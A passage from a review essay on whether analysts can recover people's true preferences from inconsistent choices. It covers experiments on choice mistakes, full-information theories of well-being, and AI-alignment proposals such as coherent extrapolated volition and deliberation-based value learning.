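Bernheim and colleagues found reasons to distrust both newer tests. People often reported low confidence because they weren't sure a gamble would pay off or because they liked the options about equally, even though they didn't think they had chosen badly. Pattern matching went wrong partly because some participants mistook the tasks without risk for gambles. When participants understood the tasks, both patterns remained strong for real gambles but became much weaker in the tasks without risk. The test of understanding was more trustworthy,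 but it missed a substantial fraction of the bad choices in tasks with a correct answer.

An analyst can combine several tests, so one may catch an error that another misses. Wrongly flagging a sound choice is worse than missing an error, because the analyst then discards evidence of what the person wants. This is a good reason to start by checking people's understanding and to respond to low confidence by asking further questions.

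These results also weaken the case for fully correcting the unconscious patient's answer. The common ratio effect is one of the patterns that probability weighting is meant to explain, and it persisted among people who understood the gambles they faced. They might still have been making other errors, since the test of understanding misses many. But a doctor who lowers the value of the patient's condition from 0.85 to 0.57 assumes that expected utility theory is the right standard for the patient, which the experiments do not establish. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who understood his options and chose the best one by his own standards should have had different standards.

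## Whether a coherent preference lies beneath inconsistent choices

Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no consistent ranking beneath a person's choices, although analysts who remove the errors from those choices expect to find one. Experimenters have also studied the question by showing people their own inconsistent choices and asking whether they want to change them. The results depend a good deal on the kind of inconsistency and on whose answers the experimenters count.

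### The inner rational agent

The cafeteria director wants to know what her customers really prefer because what they buy depends on where she puts the food. If their underlying preferences also depended on where she put it, knowing them wouldn't help her decide. So the preferences she needs must be the same in every context. According to Infante and colleagues, Sunstein and Thaler assume that people have such preferences but never defend the assumption.

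The preferences must also be the customer's own, which makes their consistency harder to explain. An analyst can rank electricity tariffs by price, but there is no comparable standard for ranking cake and fruit. She could rank them by some objective measure of well-being, but then she could apply that measure directly and would not need to reconstruct anyone's preferences.

So the consistency has to come from how the customer would reason if nothing went wrong. Yet economists who reconstruct preferences describe this reasoning only as free of flaws such as inattention and weak self-control. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't explain how it works either, because the theory lists conditions that preferences should satisfy but not how anybody arrives at such preferences. Infante and colleagues conclude that these economists implicitly treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological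 shell. In this model, the agent's preferences are already consistent, but the shell gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly.

Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, reflective thinking (System 2). Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself, as it would have to if it were the inner agent. Reflective thinking evolved later, and it may mainly help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

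### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

The argument's last step is that people's choices might still depend on context even if every error were removed. Sunstein and Thaler joke that economists expect people to think like Albert Einstein, remember as much as an IBM computer and have the willpower of Gandhi, and Infante and colleagues imagine a person who really has all these abilities.

A thought experiment begins with Joe, an ordinary man who chooses between cake and fruit according to which is more prominent, and would even pay slightly more for the more prominent one. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every fact in any publication or database. He is otherwise the same as Joe, with the same tastes and feelings. On Sunstein and Thaler's account, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers. Would SuperReasoner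 choose the same food regardless of which was more prominent?

Joe might not see the options as the same from one day to the next. The game theorist Michael Bacharach pointed out that Joe may compare "the cake at the front" with "the apple at the back" on one day, and "the apple at the front" with "the cake at the back" on another. His choices contradict each other only if the cake at the front and the cake at the back count as the same thing, which decision theory doesn't establish.

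Most people would reply that a cake's position is no reason to value it more. If SuperReasoner agrees, he can't judge the cake to be better than the fruit when the cake is at the front and worse when it is at the back. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts settled that the fruit was better, he would take it, because he has the self-control to resist any temptation. But the facts may not settle which is better. He could calculate the result of any formula for weighing health against enjoyment, but there may be no right formula.

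In that case SuperReasoner has no all-things-considered preference. He still has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by acting on this inclination. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do, without there being any error to remove.

Completeness, as economists call it, requires a rational person to have a preference between any two options. SuperReasoner could satisfy this requirement by settling on a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, but the director would learn nothing about Joe from a ranking made up for that purpose.

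The risk of exploitation, a common defence of requiring consistent preferences, doesn't justify the requirement in every case. A trader could exploit some people with inconsistent preferences by offering them a series of exchanges that each look attractive but together leave them poorer. But someone who refuses every exchange, whatever she owns, is safe from this, even though no single ranking of the goods would explain her behaviour.

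The case shows that correcting people's errors can leave their choices inconsistent, but not that it usually does. It assumes that the relative value of cake and fruit is undetermined. If Joe were diabetic, the facts might well settle the matter, and an analyst could reconstruct his preference without assuming much about his inner life. The argument is strongest when important considerations conflict and nobody knows how to weigh them. This is true of many decisions people need help with, such as whether to risk an operation.

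### Correcting a preference or making a new one

Infante and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story about the statistician Leonard Savage. He chose $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also chose a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people choose the same way. This pair of choices, known as the Allais paradox, violates the axioms of expected utility theory, which Savage himself defended.

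To resolve the conflict, Savage imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Ticket drawn | First choice: safe option | First choice: gamble | Second choice: 11% option | Second choice: 10% option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In both cases, the two options pay the same if ticket 12 or higher is drawn, so Savage ignored those tickets. Each choice was then between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

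Savage had considered a third choice, about which he felt more confident, and revised his second choice to agree with it. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it led him to the only correct answer. Other reflections might have led him to keep his second choice and change the first. The story shows that someone who accepts the axioms can find consistent preferences he is willing to live with, but not that he had them before he started looking.

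The same doubt applies to an analyst who explains the Allais paradox by misweighted probabilities. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimated weighting function for gains, going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight of a prize, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. These weights could explain Savage's first choices. But people who have just been told that an outcome has a 1% chance would say 1% if asked how likely it was. They choose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but they have no false belief for the analyst to correct.

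Infante and colleagues would still allow a doctor to use such a correction if she described it differently. An economist who maps unemployment has to assign every job seeker one home address, although some have two homes and others have none. She doesn't claim to have discovered where they truly live. Similarly, a doctor could make a patient's inconsistent answers consistent enough to use, while admitting that the result is partly arbitrary. This would be more honest, but she could no longer tell the patient's family that the treatment was what he really wanted.

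### Hausman's replies

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has done more than the economists to explain what a purified preference would be. According to Infante and colleagues, his 2012 book defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. A person prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks is relevant to their value. On this definition, preferences are more like judgements than feelings, and people can have good or bad reasons for them.

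This definition explains why preferences should be consistent. If Jill has taken everything into account, she can't judge A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Nor can her ranking vary with something she agrees is irrelevant. But Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, and SuperReasoner's cake and fruit could be such a case. He says only that preferences must be complete if they are to determine every choice.

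*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) summarises Hausman's 2016 reply to the critics. In his view, economists can find it useful to attribute a latent preference to someone without believing that it exists inside her. They offer an account of what matters most to her, which she can affirm or dispute. This is a good reply to the charge that reconstruction requires an inner agent. It is less helpful when the person is unconscious, or when she would affirm either of two incompatible accounts, depending on which she heard first.

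Hausman has since changed his mind. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he agrees with the critics that Sunstein and Thaler's approach commits them to an inner rational agent, and looks for a way to justify nudges without one. He accepts that choices based on false beliefs are mistakes. His harder example is Mary, a borderline diabetic who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse one evening and regrets it in the morning. She knew the risks and wanted the mousse. Her regret doesn't prove that she chose wrongly, just as Hausman's wanting toast one morning and cereal the next doesn't prove that he did. She may be a committed dieter who slipped, or a lover of food who hasn't shaken off a strict upbringing, and policymakers can't tell which.

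Hausman would therefore judge choices by prudential rules of thumb. Fruit is healthier than mousse, better health is good for people, and mousse has no other generally important advantage. By these rules, Mary's second helping was a mistake because it was likely to harm her, whatever her "true" preferences were. Because the rules don't hold for everyone, he thinks they are a questionable basis for coercion but good enough for measures people can easily ignore, such as putting the fruit in front.

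Hausman's new standard avoids the objection about latent preferences because it doesn't use them. But it replaces the question of what Mary wants with the question of what is usually good for people like her. Someone has to pick the rules of thumb, and even his example is more controversial than he suggests, since many people would call pleasure an important advantage of mousse. We also have no rule of thumb for some choices, such as how much a lost mug is worth or how great a risk of death a patient should accept to escape a chronic condition.

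### Offering people a rule

If Hausman's 2016 reply is right, researchers should be able to test a reconstruction by asking people whether they accept it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did something similar with axioms, which are rules that consistent choices should follow. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw diagrams of six rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries that paid between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have the experimenters apply it or to make the relevant choice themselves. Suppose the experimenters drew one rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, to determine a participant's payment. She would first pick her favourite from lotteries A, B and C. If she picked A and had adopted the rule, the experimenters would also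 give her A in a choice between A and B. Otherwise she would choose between A and B herself. Participants therefore had a reason to refuse any rule they expected to give them a lottery they would not have chosen.

Some people might adopt rules just to save effort or to please the experimenters. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule. For example, the reversed version of transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants adopted the genuine rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

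The second stage consisted of 33 lottery choices, many of which had produced violations in earlier studies. Wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had adopted next to the lottery choices that conflicted with it. They could drop the rule, change the lottery choices, do both or do neither, with no option recommended. Their revised decisions could also determine their payment, so they had a reason to decide carefully. The table shows what they did. Its percentages leave out a few cases in which people did both, or changed their lottery choices but still broke the rule.

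| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed lottery choice | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
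| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, replacing it in both doesn't change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, mixing both with the same third lottery doesn't change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
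| All reversed rules | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict by changing either their choices or the rule, but not both, they kept the genuine rule 79% of the time and the reversed rule 36% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore interpret many of the violations as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. People may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged them $1 to make their own choices, and so gave them more conflicts to resolve, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Or they may not have understood the conflict. Ninety percent of participants adopted stochastic dominance, the most popular rule, yet people left about half of the violations of it in place. It seems unlikely that so many of them had thought of a good reason to prefer worse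 odds.

Resolving a conflict between choices doesn't reveal which preference was there all along. If someone picks lottery A from A, B and C, but picks B when offered only A and B, she can restore consistency by changing either answer. The consistency rule doesn't determine which one she should keep. Savage faced this difficulty, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to solve it.

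### Which violations people treat as mistakes

The evidence is weakest for independence, the rule Savage relied on when he ignored tickets 12 to 100. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment on this rule with 500 people. Three quarters adopted it and one quarter adopted the reversed version. But when people saw that their lottery choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was genuine or reversed. Some of these revisions probably came from confusion or a willingness to follow whatever rule was on the screen. People with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their lottery choices than to drop the rule, while high scorers did each about equally often.

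Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people. They confirm that people say they want to follow the rules, but find evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The replication focused on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the findings about the other rules probably rest on the original, smaller sample. The lack of evidence for consistency is surprising, since people changed their lottery choices in 79% of conflicts with that rule. But the original experiment had only seven violations of the reversed consistency rule, too few for a useful comparison.

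Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules, even when someone points them out. If this is right, more people should correct themselves when the rules are easier to understand. Benjamin and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on this, because they broke independence down into six simpler axioms.

The participants were 596 students at Cornell University, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. At 35, they could choose a safe investment or a risky one. If they took the risk, their investments would do well or badly with equal probability, and they would choose again at 50. The students saw the same options in several forms. For example, one screen showed a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another showed the combined 25% chance. The researchers then put inconsistent answers side by side and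 asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both cases. Students could change either answer, both or neither.

A group of 237 students came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their inconsistent choices across the different forms fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and choices that ran in a circle fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. The students revised inconsistent pairs 46.0% of the time but already consistent pairs only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't simply changing answers whenever they could. This check isn't conclusive, because students who guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers would have behaved the same way.

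One kind of inconsistency did not decline when students reconsidered their choices. Some screens showed only the choice at age 50, while others also showed, in grey, what could have happened but had not. According to one of the six axioms, the greyed-out possibilities should make no difference, but some students chose differently when they saw them. Perhaps these students cared about how their situation compared with what might have been. If so, an analyst who ignored the greyed-out possibilities would be leaving out something that mattered to them, as Bacharach's point about the cake would suggest.

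Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a standard model of risk-taking to the students' answers. After the students reconsidered, the random variation in their answers fell by 70%, while their average level of risk aversion showed no systematic change, although the estimates were imprecise. We would expect this if the students had stable attitudes to risk and reconsidering removed some of the noise. But students with no prior preference who settled on one of their two answers more or less at random could have produced a similar result.

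### Counting the people who reject the rules

Other experimenters have found that people often stand by their inconsistent choices. In papers from 2024 and 2025, Humphrey and Kruse challenged participants with arguments about the specific choices they had made. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants often kept their choices and thought them reasonable in the circumstances. Slovic and Tversky found much the same in 1974, with 29 people and hypothetical gambles.

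Humphrey and Kruse also object that Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had adopted a rule and then broken it. The table above therefore leaves out anyone who rejected a rule at the start and then knowingly broke it, which would be the clearest case of an intentional violation. Benjamin and colleagues worry that presenting rules in the abstract, without mentioning any reason to break them, may have pushed people towards endorsing them.

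Herweg and colleagues changed the design to meet these objections. They dropped the reversed rules, because any sensible rule looks attractive next to an absurd one. They let everyone review all of their choices for a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. They also used lotteries for which people might have a reason to break the rule, and showed what each lottery would pay in the same circumstances. One of the choices was:

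| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and lottery 2 has a 38% chance, so stochastic dominance requires choosing lottery 1. But someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing she could have had €30. If she particularly dislikes that kind of regret, she may have a reason to choose lottery 2.

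The main results cover four rules and come from 237 participants at the University of Bonn. Participants adopted the rules 61% of the time on average, from 40% for branch independence to 83% for stochastic dominance. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up not endorsing the rule and still broke it. About a quarter of the cases were one or the other, and about 70% of these were intentional.

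The researchers could classify just under half of the participants individually. Of those classified, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% broke them only intentionally. The other participants gave mixed or unclear answers, so the people who clearly rejected at least one rule made up about 23% of all participants.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which participants the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had adopted the rule at the start, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell from 45% to 13% for stochastic dominance, from 73% to 43% for transitivity, and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. People tend to correct themselves after breaking a rule if they like it in the abstract, but not otherwise.

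Herweg and colleagues are right to include people who reject the rules, but their definition of an intentional violation may be too broad. A participant who wanted to make her own choices, broke the rule without noticing and then clicked through the final stage would count as having broken it intentionally. She may have objected only to having someone else apply the rule. In about 29% of the cases they call intentional, the person changed her mind about the rule, so fatigue can't explain every case, but the evidence that people meant to reject the rule is weaker in the rest.

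### What an analyst can correct

An analyst can expect many people to welcome correction of some kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a patient prefers treatment A to B, B to C and C to A. If her doctor points this out, she will quite likely agree that something is wrong. Even so, the doctor should let her decide which preference to give up, because no experiment shows that one of the three is the true one. If she is unconscious, the doctor has to find some other reason for choosing between her conflicting answers.

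An analyst has much less support for correcting answers because they violate independence. That rule is central to expected utility theory, and therefore to the numerical correction of the unconscious patient's answers. Participants in these experiments often kept answers that violated it, and it is unclear whether those who changed their answers had been persuaded or were just going along with the procedure. The doctor would need evidence that this patient regarded his own dislike of risk as an error.

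The experiments also provide little evidence about disagreements over values. Participants chose alone between sums of money, and their choices affected nobody else. To reconsider a gamble, a person needs to understand only the odds and her own attitude to risk. But someone who supports a reservoir when a survey mentions drought, and opposes it when the survey mentions farmland, may be torn between two things that matter. Pointing out the inconsistency won't show her how much a farm means to the family that would lose it. She might learn that by talking to them, and they could ask her to justify her answer. None of the experimenters asked participants to justify their choices to anyone affected by them.

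## Predicting what better-informed people would value

Removing the errors from someone's past choices doesn't show what she would care about if she learned something new. A resident may oppose a reservoir for consistent reasons without knowing that the town's wells are running dry. An analyst can say what she would want if she knew only by predicting how the knowledge would change her. Philosophers have argued about such predictions for decades, mainly because some of them hoped to define a person's good as what she would want if she were better informed. Researchers are now building software that could help make these predictions.

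### Railton's adviser

On the simplest desire-based theory of well-being, whatever a person wants is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects. *Full-information theories* therefore base a person's good on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. In an influential 1979 version, the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information.

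This creates a new problem, because a fully informed person has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showing times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so wouldn't want to look them up. The example is from an article on the online forum LessWrong by the user crazy88 and a co-author.

Peter Railton avoids the problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and an idealised version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his aims. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

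Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie can't tell from how he feels, and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear fluids and how quickly they would help, so he would want Lonnie to want them. On Railton's account, the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises that they are. A doctor who spots the dehydration can give the same advice without imagining Lonnie-Plus.

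The adviser's recommendations need not be moral. Railton accepts that some people might be better off with things that others find repulsive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) concludes that an AI system that follows people's informed preferences would need further limits on what it may do, because someone can be rational and well informed and still want to hurt others.

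The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and a new battery would be pointless. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information lets a person respond to an option as it really is. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might cleanse her palate between flavours, although her own liking is all that makes one flavour the best for her. This is convincing for ice cream because tasting leaves her much the same person, but living through several careers might change her.

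### Lives that one person cannot compare

In 1994, David Sobel raised some of the best-known objections to full-information theories. As crazy88 and the co-author explain, he starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, if the adviser has to compare a monk's life with a trader's and trades first, he will bring a trader's tastes and habits into the monastery.

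Sobel considers an adviser who lives several lives, forgetting each before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering life in a monastery alongside years of trading may be very different from having lived there and known nothing else. The process might also drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that he stays sane, but then he may no longer resemble the person he is advising.

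Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes her example of a person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each choice would develop some of the person's sensibilities and suppress others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference between them.

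Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that the difficulty might disappear if the adviser had to know only what the person herself is capable of knowing. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, argues that the weak point in Sobel's argument is the assumption that the adviser must never err. Without that assumption, the adviser can compare lives imperfectly, as people do when they choose a career.

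These replies work better for some purposes than others. A philosopher who defines a person's good as whatever the adviser recommends can't allow the adviser to be wrong. But a decision-maker only wants a better guide than people's present opinions. To predict what residents would think of a reservoir, she may need an adviser who understands what it is like to lose a farm or run out of water, but she doesn't need one who has lived every possible life.

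### The order of learning

Even an adviser who could absorb everything might reach different conclusions depending on what he learned first. Railton argues in a footnote that we can often say how one new fact would change someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would not want to act on his craving. Since a large change in belief can consist of many small ones, we might work out what A+ would want by adding up their effects. But this works only if their order doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'".

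If Lonnie is like the teacher in Cailloux's example, whose decision depends on the order of the arguments, there are two fully informed versions of him who give different advice. Time causes a similar difficulty, which Sobel called the problem of too many voices. A woman's outlook changes between 20 and 60, and her informed selves at those ages may disagree. Favouring one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other.

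Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally good for A. A commenter on Gwern's post goes further, suggesting that if some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. This is sensible, and Bernheim and Rangel likewise leave options unranked when a person's choices conflict. It also means that an analyst can say what someone would want if informed only when most of the ways that person might become informed lead to the same conclusion.

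### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Rosati also objects that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, but her adviser may care about different things. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this makes them feel, her adviser needs empathy. If the woman lacks empathy, she may be unmoved to learn that an empathetic version of her would want her to be gentler. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want her to.

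Rosati has doubts about how far this objection goes. According to Shemmer, she accepts that an informed viewpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us seek a better-informed view. In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to her by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to her adviser, even though his advice doesn't appeal to her yet.

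Shemmer also objects that Railton doesn't say what standard the adviser should use to turn his own desires into advice for somebody whose situation is different. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path even if doing so isn't good for the neighbour. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, so the definition would become circular.

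Shemmer considers a requirement that avoids the circle. The adviser must be able, at least in principle, to justify his advice to the actual person or to someone she has good reason to trust. For example, an informed self might convert to a religion although the facts he has learned permit conversion without requiring it. He might want his actual self to convert too, but could give him no good reason to. Shemmer thinks the theory doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being even with this requirement.

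However, the requirement is useful as a rule for prediction. An analyst who claims that a resident would support the reservoir if she were informed should be able to name the information that would change her mind, so that someone can give it to her. If she understands it and still objects, the analyst needs a better argument than the claim that she would agree if she were wiser.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

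In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a collective version of this idea, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would do so where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

A comment under crazy88's article explains how an AI might predict what a better-informed person would want, using the example of someone about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The AI first builds a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions, including the decision to drink. It then separates what he wants from what he believes, replaces his false belief with its own accurate one, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that he will refuse the glass. The AI could also let the model reason for longer or learn more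 about itself. These steps are meant to be definite enough for a computer to approximate, whereas telling an AI to do what is wise gives its programmers no more to implement than telling a chess program to make good moves.

The article argues that Yudkowsky's proposal escapes some of the objections to Railton, because Railton wants to say what a person's good *is*, while Yudkowsky wants a way of finding out, which can tolerate some error. The article describes one form of the proposal, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI would simulate several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of these versions would sit in a parliament, where they would vote and trade votes.

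No member of the parliament has to live more than one life, so nobody needs to lose and recover memories, and voting gives the many versions of the person a way to reach a decision. But none of the members knows all the lives they are comparing. Somebody also has to choose the members, and if most of the possible versions had gone mad, choosing at random would give most of the seats to mad versions. A parliament can also have majority cycles, and what the person supposedly wants would then depend on the order of the votes. Trading votes might break the cycle, but the result would then depend partly on how well each version bargained.

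The authors are less sure how to answer another of Sobel's objections. An adviser used to near-perfection might think that an ordinary life is not worth living, much as a healthy person might think this of life after a severe brain injury. His judgement would reflect the contrast with his own life more than the quality of the ordinary one. Some members of the parliament might be biased in the same way.

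Separating wants from beliefs is easy in the bleach example because the man clearly wants to live. According to the comment, though, an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. If people are like SuperReasoner, who knows every relevant fact and still takes whichever food is in front, correcting their false beliefs won't leave them with stable wants.

The collective result may also be unfamiliar to everyone. Yudkowsky guessed that his procedure would look for an outcome acceptable across the range of possible extrapolations, which might not be one that any actual person would vote for. Rosati's objection would then apply to humanity as a whole, because people could reasonably ask why they should accept a wish that none of them recognises.

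### Deliberation as a definition of what someone wants

Another approach in AI research, associated with Paul Christiano, looks for a user's actual preferences in the conclusions she would reach by deliberating. She might deliberate herself, alone or with others, or developers might train an AI system to predict the outcome of a very long deliberation. Christiano thinks an AI system could start with only a minimal understanding of her values, provided that it remained under human control and could help her act on them once it had learned more.

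This standard is closer to the person than A+ is, because it starts from how she actually thinks. But a more faithful copy of human deliberation is not always a better guide to what people want, because it also reproduces predictable errors. People judge unfamiliar things badly. Someone who reflects alone for a long time may get stuck or talk herself into something absurd, and groups often do no better.

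Developers could try to remove the errors, but they would need to know which parts of the deliberation are errors. Mistakes in arithmetic and forgotten facts are easy to classify. It is harder to classify the generosity that rich participants in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment showed mainly towards people they had chatted with. A developer who treated their attachment to the group as a bias would predict that a long deliberation leaves the rich about as selfish as before, while one who treated it as a moral insight would predict that they become less selfish. Either developer would have decided part of the question she meant to leave to the users.

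### Value rankings from choices and written reasons

Existing methods fall well short of predicting what better-informed people would value. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert et al., 2024) presents a way to estimate how people currently rank their values from their choices and what they write about those choices. These estimates are a starting point for such predictions.

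The data come from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in April and May 2020. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead, leaving the matter to residents, or generating energy on a large scale in a few places. They could also write a reason for each option they supported, and 876 people did, giving 3,229 reasons in total. Four annotators identified the values mentioned in these reasons, and Liscio and colleagues used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

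To rank a person's values from her choices alone, the researchers made a table of which values were relevant to which options. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mentioned it. Each value's score was the total number of points the person had given to the options it was relevant to.

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to having the municipality take the lead and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. All five values are relevant to the first option, but only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to the second, so those two score 100 and the other three score 60. However, her only written reason is that somebody has to take charge, which expresses the value of leadership.

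Liscio and colleagues give her written reason priority over her choices. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. They therefore expect her to mention any value that influenced her choice. When her reason for an option mentions one value but her choices rank another above it, their method stops counting that option's points towards the higher-ranked value. In this example, cost-effectiveness and nature each lose 60 points.

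| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after giving priority to the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

A final step breaks ties in favour of values the person mentioned, so leadership comes first. The result also shows a flaw in the method, because cooperation and self-determination now rank above cost-effectiveness even though the resident mentioned none of the three. Cost-effectiveness lost rank for not being mentioned only because it had started out above leadership, which she did mention. The full method also corrects conflicts between the reasons a person gives for different options, but this resident gave only one reason.

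Liscio and colleagues tested their methods by asking two evaluators to read each participant's choices and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to that person. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the method based on choices alone. Ranking values by how often a person mentioned them did nearly as well.

This support is weaker than it sounds. The method based on choices alone was easy to beat, because cost-effectiveness was relevant to every option and so the method ranked it first, or tied for first, for every participant. The evaluators also agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both of them judged, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

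Giving priority to reasons is debatable. People may write down whatever sounds respectable, or leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention. A resident who says nothing about cost may still refuse to pay more tax. The method also has no reasons to use for the 500 participants who didn't write any.

Liscio and colleagues suggest going back to participants whose choices and reasons conflict most. If an AI system has misread a participant's reasons, she can correct it. If it has read them correctly, she can reflect on the conflict and change her choices or add another reason. They simulated the correction step by retrieving the annotators' labels for these people's reasons and using them to train a language model. This improved the estimated rankings no faster than picking participants at random. One difficulty was that the procedure tended to select people who had written little,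 as well as people whose choices and reasons conflicted. A ranking based on one or two reasons consists mostly of ties, so it differs greatly from a ranking based on choices.

### Language models that answer for individuals

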